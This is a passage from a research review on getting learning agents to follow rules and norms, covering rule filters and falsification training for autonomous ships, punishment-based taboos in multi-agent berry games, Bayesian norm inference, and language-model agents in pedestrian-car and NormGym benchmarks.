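Krasowski and Althoff imposed the regulations as a hard constraint. They simulated a 175-metre container ship on the open sea, with one other ship and a goal about 4.5 km away. Every ten seconds, the learning agent steering the container ship chose an acceleration and a rate of turn from a fixed list, after a filter had removed the options that would break a rule.

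To build the filter, the researchers first wrote the regulations in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. In simplified form, their crossing rule is

G (crossing → F[0, 130] turn ∧ F[60, 200] clear)

G means "at every moment", and F[a, b] means "at some point between a and b seconds from now". So if the ship must give way in a crossing that will last at least a minute, it must turn right by at least 20° within 130 seconds, and the ships must stop being on a collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds from now. The regulations don't give these figures, so the researchers had to choose what "early" and "substantial" meant. They note that badly chosen values could make the rules impossible to satisfy.

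To detect which rule applies, the software first checks whether the ships would collide within seven minutes if both held their course and speed. If so, it uses their relative positions and headings to classify the encounter as head-on, crossing, overtaking, or one in which the learning agent's ship must stand on. Krasowski and Althoff prove that at most one of these can apply to the same two ships at once.

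The actions left to the ship depend on the result:

- With no encounter, the ship may take any ordinary action.
- As the stand-on vessel, it has only one permitted action, which is to hold its course and speed.
- As the give-way vessel, it may choose only manoeuvres that begin with a large enough turn in the right direction. The software simulates each candidate for up to 200 seconds, adding further turning or acceleration if necessary. It permits a manoeuvre if the ships stay apart and are no longer on a collision course at the end. Once the ship has begun a manoeuvre, it must follow it through until the danger has passed.

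These checks assume that the other ship follows the rules. In case it does not, the software also calculates everywhere that ship could reach in the next three minutes. If any of those places lies on the learned ship's path, a fixed emergency controller takes over. The controller normally steers the learned ship behind the other ship, but turns it 90° if the other ship is coming almost straight at it, or accelerates it away if the danger is almost directly behind and speeding up is enough.

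The guarantee covers compliance with the researchers' version of the rules but does not rule out collisions. Krasowski and Althoff could not prove that the emergency manoeuvres minimise risk, because the regulations do not define what minimising risk means.

### What the filter achieved and what it cost

The researchers trained three groups of ten ships. All gained 50 for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision. The first group had no other incentive to avoid ships. The second also had the penalty designed by Meyer and colleagues, and the third had both that penalty and the filter. The researchers also tested the first two groups with the filter added after training. These are the results for artificial encounters that the ships had not trained on:

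| Training | Filter in tests | Reached goal | Collided | Violations per voyage | Average voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 566 s |
| Penalty | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 544 s |
| No penalty | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 678 s |
| Penalty | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 702 s |
| Penalty and filter | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 647 s |

Ships that trained with the filter never collided and never broke a rule, and they reached the goal almost as often as ships with no penalty and no filter. Their voyages took 14% longer on average. For a designer who can accept that delay, the filter was clearly the better way to get ships to follow the rules here.

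The penalty reduced violations by only about 15%. A penalty with different settings might reduce them more. Krasowski and Althoff kept the settings that Meyer and colleagues had chosen for a model ship with a top speed of 2 m/s, but the container ship could reach 9.5 m/s.

The violation counts are also a poor measure of how often the ships without a filter failed to yield. The other ship in these encounters sailed an almost straight course, even when it should have given way. A learned ship with priority therefore had good reason to turn away early, and some of the violations were probably sensible evasions of this kind. Each ten-second step of turning away counted as a separate violation, while failing to give way throughout a whole encounter counted as just one.

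Krasowski and Althoff repeated the tests in 49 encounters taken from a month of recorded traffic off the coast of the United States, replacing one of the two ships with a trained one. This tested whether the training transferred to new places and to courses that real ships had sailed, under the same rule. The ships trained with the filter reached the goal in 78.2% of attempts, again without violations or collisions. Ships trained and tested without the filter reached it in 83.1% of attempts with no penalty and 84.7% with one, and both groups collided in 0.41% of attempts. If each of the ten ships in a group sailed each encounter once, that is two collisions in 490 voyages per group, so these tests are weak evidence of how much the filter improved safety in ordinary traffic. The penalty did not reduce violations here (0.82 per voyage with it and 0.75 without).

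### Whether the ship itself learned to yield

Krasowski and Althoff added the filter to ships that had trained without it, but they did not turn it off for ships that had trained with it. Their results therefore do not show whether those ships would give way without the filter, though the way it works gives some reason to doubt that they would.

The ship's neural network gives every action a score, and the software turns the scores of the permitted actions into probabilities. When the ship must stand on, the one permitted action has a probability of 1 whatever its score, so training does not push that score up. When the ship must give way, every permitted action begins with a proper turn, so the ship learns which turn works best. Like other agents behind a filter, it does not learn that yielding is better than going on. In open water, the ship learns that heading for the goal earns reward,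 and with the filter off, it might also head for the goal during an encounter.

The ships did adapt to the filter in other ways. They could take any ordinary action before an encounter began, and they lost a small amount of reward whenever the emergency controller took over. In the artificial encounters, the controller was in charge 6% of the time for ships trained under the filter and 10% of the time for ships given the filter only after training. The ships trained under the filter may have learned to approach others in ways less likely to end in an emergency. Such a habit could persist after the filter is removed, although it is not the same as giving way.

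The Snake experiments by Könighofer and colleagues are a further reason for doubt. The equivalent test for ships would be to switch off the filter after training, which would be easy to do with the existing simulator. The test should count failures to give way separately from failures to stand on, and include the ships that trained without a filter for comparison.

In the artificial encounters, adding a filter after training cut the share of voyages that reached the goal by more than 40 percentage points. Krasowski and Althoff think the filter took the ships into situations that had rarely or never come up in training. In the recorded encounters, which were less demanding, the share fell by 5 points or less.

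### Training on the encounters a ship gets wrong

A ship trained with penalties learns only from the encounters it meets, and most random voyages do not produce a difficult one. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for encounters in which the ship broke the rules, a method engineers call falsification, and trained the ship on those.

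The search needs a measure of how close the ship came to breaking a rule, as well as whether it did. The researchers gave each voyage a score, scaled roughly in seconds, that is positive if the ship complied and negative if it did not. For example, if a ship has turned only 10° of the required 20°, it would need about 12 seconds at its fastest rate of turn to cover the remaining 10°, so this part of the rule scores about −12.

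The software starts with random positions and varies how the other ship steers and accelerates. If no give-way duty arises, it looks for movements that bring the ships closer to an encounter. Once one does, it looks for movements that lower the learned ship's score. The other ship must obey the regulations throughout, so that any failure can be attributed to the learned ship. After at most 320 tries, the software adds the encounter to a pool of the 1,024 most recent ones, on which the learned ship trains. The search then begins again with the updated policy.

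Müller and colleagues tried three search algorithms, with ten training runs for each, and all three gave similar results. The comparison group trained on random encounters with the same rewards:

| | Trained on random encounters | Trained by falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Reached goal, random tests | 75.1% | 44–47% |
| Had a duty to give way, random tests | 21.0% | 33–38% |
| Complied when it had a duty, random tests | 78.3% | 89–90% |
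| Complied when it had a duty, adversarial tests | 35.9% | 72–73% |

Training by falsification doubled the compliance rate in the adversarial tests, which used encounters that the search had produced during training, and halved the failure rate in random encounters. But ships trained this way also got into more encounters where they had to give way. They broke a rule in about 3.5 of every 100 random voyages, compared with 4.3 for the comparison group. Total breaches therefore fell much less than the failure rate did.

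The drop in completed voyages was much larger. Müller and colleagues show that the ships trained by falsification made wider turns to avoid others, and describe a trade-off between complying and reaching the goal. The time limit may have made that trade-off look worse, because a ship that gave way properly but arrived late would have counted as a failure. A voyage lasted at most 20 minutes, and the goal was typically about 10 km away. At 10 m/s, the top of the preferred speed range, a ship needed nearly 17 minutes to reach it in a straight line, which left little time for a detour.

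Even after this training, ships failed to give way in about one in ten of the random encounters that required it. The researchers propose adding a filter when the ship goes into service. The filter should have less to correct in a ship that already gives way most of the time, but Krasowski and Althoff's results suggest that a ship may perform badly with a filter it has not trained with.

### When a third ship arrives

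Both studies used only two ships, because the regulations can be impossible to follow with three. If a ship steered by a learned policy is being overtaken by one ship while another crosses from its right, it must hold its course for the first and turn for the second. A filter that enforced both duties would leave it with no permitted action.

The regulations do not say what the learned ship should do when it must give way to a crossing ship and stand on for one overtaking it. A designer could decide that giving way always comes first, the order Krasowski and Althoff already use when the roles of two ships change during an encounter, but the learned ship might then turn into the path of the overtaking ship. Krasowski and Althoff argue that regulators need to settle the matter before autonomous ships can enter commercial service.

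Ships can sometimes cooperate even when they cannot all comply with the rules. For example, three ships might start at the corners of a triangle and all head for its centre. Each must give way to the ship on its right and stand on, or hold its course, for the ship on its left. If all three turn right, they can go round one another as if on a roundabout, and no ship is worse off than the others, but each has broken its duty to the ship on its left.

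Ships that had learned from pairwise encounters to turn right for a ship on their right might do this. It would be a useful side effect of the convention and would not show that the ships had learned to consider one another. A better test would be an encounter in which the usual turn makes things worse for a third ship and slowing down would help everyone.

Penalties avoid the problem of having no permitted action. In the study by Larsen and colleagues, the penalties for several ships are added together, so the learned ship always has a course with the lowest total penalty, even if that course neglects one duty to fulfil another. Other designers reduce the number of ships the learner considers. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhao, 2024) describes two examples. Zhao and Roh (2019) divided the water around a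 ship into four regions and considered only the nearest vessel in each. Chun and colleagues (2021) considered only the vessel with the highest collision risk. This makes the pairwise rules simpler to apply, but the ship may turn away from one vessel towards another that it has ignored.

Wang and Zhao instead trained several ships together and let them exchange short messages. Each ship could observe only part of its surroundings and had to reach its destination while following the COLREGs. During training, the software that evaluated a ship's actions had access to all the ships' observations and actions, but afterwards each ship acted on its own observations and the messages it received. Wang and Zhao report that the ships developed a consistent way of communicating, used it to fill gaps in their observations, and did much better than ships trained with single-agent methods.

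This is probably closer to how ships would have to settle an encounter that the regulations leave open. But Wang and Zhao model the task as fully cooperative, with one reward shared by all the ships, so each ship has a reason to yield whether or not a rule requires it. The cars trained by Pal and colleagues also had such a reason. An independent learner with the same radio might gain by misleading the others about where it was going.

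## Norms enforced by the other learning agents

In the experiments with cars and ships, the designer's software decided when an agent had broken a rule, then penalized the agent or blocked the action. A designer can also leave punishment to the other agents, who must then learn both to follow the norm and to punish those who break it. Researchers have studied this in games about gathering food, so the findings apply to give-way rules only by analogy.

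### A taboo on poisonous berries

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained independent learners to collect berries on a small grid. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and included eight agents from a population of twelve. Berries came in 24 colours and grew back quickly, so agents competed little for them. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every further berry it ate was worth only 1 point. By then it had eaten other berries too, so it could hardly learn which colour was poisonous.

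Agents could also fire a beam to punish one another. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see this mark itself. The mark made punishing profitable:

| What the punisher does | Punisher | Target | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Hits an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

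A hit also removed the mark. The researchers chose the norm by setting the simulation's rules for who got a mark, but they left enforcement to the agents. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private individuals enforced them.

Agents in groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. In groups with one, agents first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only after that ate fewer taboo berries. The rewards help to explain this order. An agent gains 4 points for eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if another agent punishes it. Breaking the taboo therefore stops being worthwhile once others punish about 11% of offences, even for an agent that ignores the poison and has no other berry within reach. Until agents can punish that often, they can learn little about avoiding taboo berries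 from their rewards. Groups with the taboo earned more in total than groups without one, even after subtracting the points lost through punishment.

### How a pointless rule helped

In a third set of groups, a harmless berry was also taboo. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a "silly rule" because breaking it hurts nobody. An agent that ate the harmless berry got the same mark and risked the same punishment.

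The researchers trained 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with both. Agents with both taboos spent less time poisoned throughout training. They ate more taboo berries at first, because twice as many colours were forbidden, but later ate fewer than the agents with one taboo. The groups with the silly rule earned clearly more total reward in the third and fourth of ten equal stages of training, but had no lasting advantage. Köster and colleagues suggest that the reward lost in upholding a useless norm may have cancelled out the benefit, or that agents avoided poison partly by moving more slowly.

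The silly rule also made punishment more reliable. Some populations with only the useful taboo learned not to fire at unmarked agents but later started again, while populations with both taboos did not relapse.

The researchers attribute this to practice. A second taboo creates more offenders, so agents get more chances to learn how to chase and hit one. Once they are good at it, punishment follows an offence quickly and reliably, which makes the link between the berry and the punishment easier to learn. The final version of the study, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), keeps this explanation.

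In Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, populations with one taboo that punished more in the first 200 million steps spent less time poisoned in the next 200 million (a correlation of −0.79). The correlation was weaker in populations with both taboos (−0.5) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These correlations support the idea that practice in punishing reduces later poisoning, but they don't prove it, because a population that learned everything quickly would show the same pattern. The comparison between groups with and without the silly rule is better evidence, since the researchers decided which groups had it.

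Learning to enforce one norm made agents better at enforcing the other, but not at complying with it, because an agent has to learn each forbidden colour separately. Both norms were present throughout training, and offenders against either one bore the same mark, so punishing them was nearly the same task. Similarly, cars that learn to block queue-jumpers at junctions would become better at blocking them where lanes merge, but this would not make them yield at a merge before they had been punished there. A stronger test would introduce a new taboo after training, with a mark of a different colour, and measure how quickly the agents began to enforce it.

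The benefit also depended on the setting. Köster and colleagues varied the number of agents from 6 to 10, the number of berry colours from 16 to 28, and the delay before the poison worked from 50 to 150 steps. The silly rule tended to help more in larger groups and when the poisonous berry was harder to identify, but not consistently. The benefit was largest with eight agents, the standard group size. This peak may be partly an artefact, because the researchers chose which stages of training to compare after seeing the results for that size.

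### Learning what the group punishes

A designer can also let the agents choose the norm. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave agents only a means of punishing and a motive for using it. Each agent in their Classifier Norm Model has a second neural network, the classifier, which estimates whether the group would punish what the agent sees.

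The classifier learns from a public record. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, the record shows what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce

−(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

M is the number of such moments, c is what the potential punisher saw, z is 1 if it fired and 0 otherwise, and Ψ(c) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it would fire. The total is low when the classifier gives high probabilities to punishments that happened and low ones to those that didn't.

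An agent earns a small extra reward for firing when its classifier puts the probability at 50% or more. It loses twice that amount for firing when the probability is lower. Each agent therefore has a reason to punish whatever the others already punish.

Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with car horns. Drivers honk at behaviour they disapprove of, and a shared database of honks could teach a self-driving car the customs of a new city. They tested the model in two simpler games, both of which require agents to agree on a plan and then share the work:

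- In Allelopathic Harvest, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half prefer green in the same way. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating.
- In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow only if agents clean one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. If they clean both equally, no apples grow.

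An agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned and turns grey when it eats, so other agents can see who is working on which plan and who is probably leaving the work to others. A first hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes it for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

The comparison group used the same learning algorithm, A3C, without the extra reward for punishing the same behaviour as the group. Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, agents with the Classifier Norm Model agreed on a plan more often and earned more in total than the comparison group. In the berry game, one colour came to occupy more than half the field on average. Agents that planted nothing, or planted the second most common colour, were more likely to be punished than those that planted the leading one, which gave them a reason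 to switch.

The agents sometimes agreed on blue, although none of them preferred it. If all agents ate the same number of berries, a red field would give half of them 2 units of reward per berry and the other half 1, an average of 1.5. A blue field would give everyone 1. Blue could still become the norm if agents happened to plant it early in training and punished those who did no planting. The classifiers then learned to classify blue as approved, and the extra reward strengthened the pattern. Nothing in the model checks whether a norm is good for the group. Similarly, if drivers happened to start honking at cars that yield, because yielding holds up the traffic behind, the honking could become a norm.

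The model also works better if the agents stop updating their view of the norm. Vinitsky and colleagues froze each classifier after 50 million steps. When they left it unfrozen in the cleaning game, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once nobody breaks the norm, the classifier gets no new examples of breaches and may lose the ability to recognize them. Freezing avoids this but prevents agents from revising a poor norm. When each agent learned only from punishments it saw itself, the group did worse than with the public record but still better than the comparison group.

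Yielding would be hard for this classifier to judge. It looks at a single image, so it depends on offenders carrying a visible trace of what they did, such as the colours in these games. A car that has just pushed in looks like any other car a moment later. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier working from short video clips could learn other kinds of norm.

### Inferring the rule itself

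Agents in these games learn habits and associations. By contrast, the agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) infer explicit rules from what others do. A prohibition specifies an action and the effect that makes it wrong, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation specifies a condition, a result and a time limit. For example, if the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

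The learner assumes that everyone else knows the same norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own goals. It then updates its belief in each candidate rule by Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | actions) ∝ P(actions | rule) × P(rule)

Suppose an observer at a junction thinks there is a 5% chance that a rule requires cars to wait for traffic from the right. It expects a car to wait 90% of the time if the rule exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Each car it sees waiting triples the odds in favour of the rule, so the first raises them from 1:19 to 3:19. After six waiting cars, the probability is above 97%. A car that drives on instead would divide the odds by seven.

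In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps and considered 68 possible rules. It found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, so it accepted about two false norms for every real one. Some of these errors involved situations that never arose. For example, because the agents kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move when the river was more than 55% polluted, and it sometimes inferred that moving was forbidden at those levels. In other cases, it accepted several versions of one rule with different thresholds because it judged each rule separately, without checking whether one already explained the evidence for another.

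The newcomer learned without any agent punishing another, and it needed far less experience than the berry-gathering agents, which trained for hundreds of millions of steps. But Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had given it a list of candidate rules, a reasonably accurate model of its surroundings and a strong motive to obey any rule it inferred.

An inferred rule should also transfer differently from a trained habit. A habit of yielding weakens as a new situation looks less like the ones in training, whereas a rule applies in full wherever its conditions hold and not at all elsewhere. An agent that has inferred "wait for a car on the right at a junction" should therefore not wait in a narrow passage, however similar the passage looks. But if it has only watched junctions, "wait for a car on the right anywhere" fits the evidence equally well, and an agent that judges each rule separately could accept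 both and yield in the passage too. Which rules it accepts then depends on which rules the designer listed and how likely the agent initially considered each one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not test this, but an experimenter could read the agent's beliefs before moving it to a new situation and predict where it would yield.

The experiments also tested whether norms could survive as agents came and went. There were six agents, two in each role, and a novice replaced each one that reached the end of its life. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations often died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a novice had only one other agent in its role to learn from. Agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through and gave others less to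 observe.

In another test, three agents started with no established norms and came to share some through observation and experiment alone. Many of these norms were silly rules. A useless norm could persist without punishment because the agents were built to be reluctant to break any norm they believed in.

### Measuring how broad a norm is

Researchers can compare how widely norms apply when each norm consists of an explicit condition and action. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) did this in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, using agents called RAWL·E. Four agents gathered berries and could eat them or throw them to one another. The researchers recorded each agent's behaviour as pairs of a condition and an action, and counted a pair as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it.

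A RAWL·E agent receives a reward of 0.4 when its action improves the position of the worst-off agent, and loses 0.4 when it could have improved that position but did not. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that an unequal society should give priority to those who have least. These rewards work like ones set by the designer, because no agent punishes another, though Woodgate and colleagues call them self-directed sanctions. Agents in the comparison group lacked the module that gives these rewards, but both kinds of agent earned 0.5 for throwing a berry.

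Both groups developed norms of sharing, but the RAWL·E agents' norms had fewer conditions. One was to throw a berry when in high health. A more specific norm required high health, a medium supply of berries and a neighbour in a poor state. If each of these three features has three levels, a norm that names one level of one feature covers 9 of the 27 possible combinations, compared with 1 for a norm that names a level of all three. This count would be a simple measure of breadth, but Woodgate and colleagues compared the norms only by inspection. A better measure would also weight each combination by how often it occurs.

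The difference may partly reflect how often agents shared. When each agent had its own plot, RAWL·E agents used their sharing norms more, with an average count of 42 against 26. Woodgate and colleagues combined the norms from 2,000 episodes and merged conditions that led to the same action. Agents that throw more berries will do so in more kinds of situation, and merging those conditions produces a broader norm.

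The broader norms were associated with better results for the group. On separate plots, the RAWL·E agents' total well-being, calculated from their health and stored berries, averaged 59.8, against 51.5 for the comparison agents. The well-being of the worst-off agent averaged 10.8 against 7.2. The number of berries eaten did not differ significantly. These results do not show transfer beyond a rule, because the extra reward applied in every situation. But researchers could use the same method to study give-way rules, by listing the conditions under which trained cars yield and checking whether any fall outside the rule.

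### What enforcement costs and who pays for it

In the berry game with taboos, each correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every later berry, so the group makes up the lost points if the punishment prevents a poisoning that would have affected at least seven berries. Punishing an agent for eating the harmless berry prevents no poisoning, so it can make up the lost points only by improving enforcement of the useful taboo. This would explain why the silly rule helped in the middle of training and not at the end. A designer might drop the silly rule once agents had learned to punish, but the agents might then relapse into punishing at random, as some groups without the rule did.

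In the two games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, the agents' total reward rose even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Agents with the Classifier Norm Model fired about as often as the comparison group in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the gain must have come from choosing targets better. Vinitsky and colleagues still warn that maintaining a norm may not always be worth the effort.

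The designers also had to reward the punishers. In the game with taboos, an agent that hits a marked agent earns 35 points and loses 20. Without the 35 points, a punisher would lose 20 each time, while most of the benefit of deterring offenders would go to others. The Classifier Norm Model gives punishers an incentive through the extra reward. A company that wanted its own cars to travel as fast as possible would have no reason to include such a reward, because it would do better to leave the punishing to other companies' cars.

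If a designer withdrew the reward for punishing while agents were still learning, enforcement should collapse. Agents would first learn that punishing no longer benefits them, and others would then learn that they could break the norm safely. The agents in the studies by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan and by Woodgate and colleagues avoid the losses that come with punishment because their designers built in a willingness to comply or share. This works only when one designer controls every agent's motives.

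### With no punishers, and in new places

Köster and colleagues came close to testing what agents do when sanctions disappear. At different points in training, they placed copies of an agent in a room with only a single berry, where no other agent could punish them, and timed how long they took to reach it. Agents that had trained with the useful taboo still avoided the poisonous berry, and those that had trained with both taboos also avoided the harmless one. The harmless berry is the more telling case because only past punishment gave the agents a reason to avoid it.

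The agents could not learn in the empty room, so the test shows that a habit persists when no punishers are present, but not that it would last if the agents kept learning. An agent that could learn would soon find that the harmless berry was worth 4 points and brought no punishment. Avoiding the poisonous berry benefits the agent, but that habit might fade too, because groups without a taboo never learned to avoid that berry on their own.

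New surroundings can undo what agents learn from sanctions. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) placed a newcomer in simulated places such as cafés and shops, where it had to complete two errands under a hidden norm. The 50 norms were arbitrary and included rules about which door to use and how to queue. Any agent that broke the norm received a visible red cross, and the newcomer also lost reward when it did. The other agents followed scripts, so only the newcomer was learning.

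Li and colleagues trained a separate agent on each norm for a million steps, using deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. They tested the agents with new starting positions and errands. In familiar layouts, the better of two versions finished both errands without breaking the norm in 12.7% of tests. In unfamiliar layouts, both versions did so in only 2%. Neither version ever succeeded under any queueing norm. These norms are the closest to give-way rules because compliance depends on where other agents are.

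The sanctions also kept the newcomer from completing most of its own errands. One version completed all of them when it trained without penalties for breaches and collisions, but only 10.7% when it trained with both. The errands were possible under the norms, since a planning program that knew the norm completed every one without a breach. The learning agents might have done better with more training, as they had only a million steps, far fewer than in the berry experiments.

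## Norms imposed on language-model agents

Most of the learning agents in the experiments so far started with no knowledge of traffic, queues or manners, so any habit of yielding came from their training. Agents built on large language models, programs trained to predict text, start with much more knowledge because their training text includes highway codes, advice on manners and many stories in which one person lets another go first. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to represent people in a theory of human norms because the models begin with "substantial, historically-contingent cultural knowledge".

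Language models learn about giving way from text before a designer imposes any norm on them, which makes transfer harder to recognise. Suppose a designer penalises a model for failing to yield at junctions and then finds that it also yields in a narrow passage. The penalty may have taught it something that carried over, or the model may be drawing on text about considerate drivers who wave others through. In the second case, it would have yielded in the passage before the penalty training. An experimenter can check by testing the same model in the passage before and after that training, or by using an invented norm that no text contains.

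A designer can also impose a rule on a language model by writing it into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it acts. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state in words and apply by attending to them, from implicit norms, which experience builds into long-term memory. A rule in the prompt resembles an explicit norm, while a habit learned through fine-tuning (further training) resembles an implicit one. Deleting the rule from the prompt withdraws it at once, but a fine-tuned habit lasts until more training changes it.

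### A pedestrian, a car and three principles

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same point on crossing paths. Each player controls only their own speed. Both start with 50 points and lose some for every moment they spend speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the car's player ends with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150. If they neither collided nor changed speed, their scores would total 150, whoever went first.

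The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 adults. They sorted the games by the pair's combined score, and found three principles that separated the good encounters from the bad:

- Outcome predictability means that both players can tell early who will go first. A neural network estimated the probabilities of the three possible outcomes (pedestrian first, car first, collision), and the researchers computed their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p. If one outcome has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, the entropy is about 0.57. If all three are equally likely, it is about 1.58.
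- Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other gives it up. The researchers expressed each player's behaviour as an angle between 0° (concerned only with its own progress) and 90° (concerned only with the other's). In good encounters the two angles add up to about 90°. The sum is lower when both race and higher when both hold back.
- Advantage awareness means that the player who starts closer or faster goes first. The car also behaves a little more boldly than the pedestrian, because it loses less in a collision.

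Advantage awareness is the closest of the three to a give-way rule because it determines which player should wait. It favours the car because a crash is worse for the pedestrian. The people in the experiment played this way, but a law requiring drivers to stop for people on a crossing favours the pedestrian, and the scores can't show which norm is better.

Yang and colleagues then tested five small, fast language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. The models respond too slowly to play a game that lasts about six seconds, so each one took over a recorded player for two seconds at a time while the other player's recording ran on. Given only a description of the game, none of the models played well, despite whatever they had learned from text about crossing roads. Three ran a higher estimated risk of collision than the people they replaced, without crossing first any more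 often. A fourth crossed first more often but at a higher risk, and GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but gave up its turn too readily.

A prompt that prioritized safety over crossing first made the models avoid collisions, but they then yielded too much. Adding the three principles to the prompt worked better. Three models became safer than the human players while crossing first as often as people did, and a fourth crossed first more often at no extra risk. GPT-5.4-Mini still crossed first less often than people, though the gap was smaller than under the other prompts.

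The researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices under four prompts, so that the copies could play with people in real time. Each of 24 new participants played 72 games with these copies without being told that every partner was a program. With the prompt containing the three principles, the combined score was nearly four times as high as with the bare description and 43% higher than when two people played each other. This cooperation left neither side worse off, and the human partners scored higher with this agent than with any other, averaging 68 points.

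However, the three principles raised the combined score only 12% above the safety-first prompt's. By those figures, the safety-first prompt alone beat pairs of people by about 28%. Caution works well with people, who usually take the turn they are offered, but it can fail between two identical agents. When the researchers paired each version of the agent with itself, versions without advantage awareness consistently scored lower because they had no rule for which should wait. A head start settled this, as being on the right does in Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

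### The reinforcement-learning check

After giving the language models the principles as instructions, Yang and colleagues also tried building the principles into a reward. They used proximal policy optimisation to train two agents in the same game, starting from the same network and facing the same pool of fixed partners. One agent earned rewards for its own score, with small adjustments for progress, speed changes and collision risk. The other also lost reward when the encounter was hard to predict or the two angles did not add up to 90°.

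The estimated collision risk settled at about 15% for the task-reward agent and about 5% for the agent with the added terms. In a tournament of ten policies, the agent with the added terms had the highest individual score and the highest combined score. The task-reward agent also scored fairly high, but its partners did much worse. It behaved like the intruder at the narrow passage, which relies on the other car to brake. When it drove the car against an aggressive pedestrian, both players' scores fell to nearly zero.

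The comparison does not isolate the effect of the three principles, because the second agent's reward differed in other ways. It included both players' joint expected score, which gives an agent a reason to yield without any norm, as it did for the cars that Pal and colleagues trained. The researchers also doubled the weight on collision risk and cut the weight on progress by more than a quarter. Advantage awareness had no term of its own. A third agent with the joint score and the heavier collision weight, but without the terms for predictability and alignment, would show how much those two principles added. Several training runs of each agent would also help, since the study describes only one.

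All of these tests used the same game as in training, with one pedestrian, one car and one crossing point. The partners changed, and in the tournament the starting positions and speeds varied continuously instead of following the nine combinations that people had played. The results therefore concern transfer to new partners and starting conditions under the same rule. Yang and colleagues suggest that the principles could also guide delivery robots and other machines that work around people, but this remains to be tested.

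### NormGym and norms that no text contains

The NormGym benchmark, in which Q-learning agents did so poorly, was designed mainly for language models. Its 50 invented norms belong to four families:

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue bends two steps to the right, then runs straight |
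| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent may be in a marked zone |

The allocation example works much like a give-way rule for a narrow passage, because an agent that arrives while another is inside has to wait.

Because the norms are invented, a model gets less help from recalling what it has read. Each norm is one of several similar variants, so a model may know from text that people queue at counters without knowing that this queue bends to the right, or by how many steps. Li and colleagues also designed every test so that the direct route to the goal would break the norm. A planning program that ignored the norms failed every time, so an agent could not comply by luck.

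The newcomer first spends 200 steps in a simulated café, observing the other agents and any sanctions. At each step, it writes down what it thinks the norm is. Its last answer then stays fixed while it attempts new errands in the café and in a layout it has not seen. An attempt succeeds only if the newcomer completes both errands without breaching the norm.

| | Café | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
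| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The human figures cover half the norms and use the best result from about four people on each, so they show that the tasks are possible, but not how well a typical person would do. It is more useful to compare the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which complied about twice as often when it was given the norm in words. This means its main difficulty was finding out what the norm was. The models mostly still applied what they had worked out when they were moved to a new place, though the norm and its enforcement stayed the same.

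Under the queueing norms, the Q-learning agents never succeeded, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.7% of tests in the café and 54.2% in new layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 20.8% and 29.2%, respectively.

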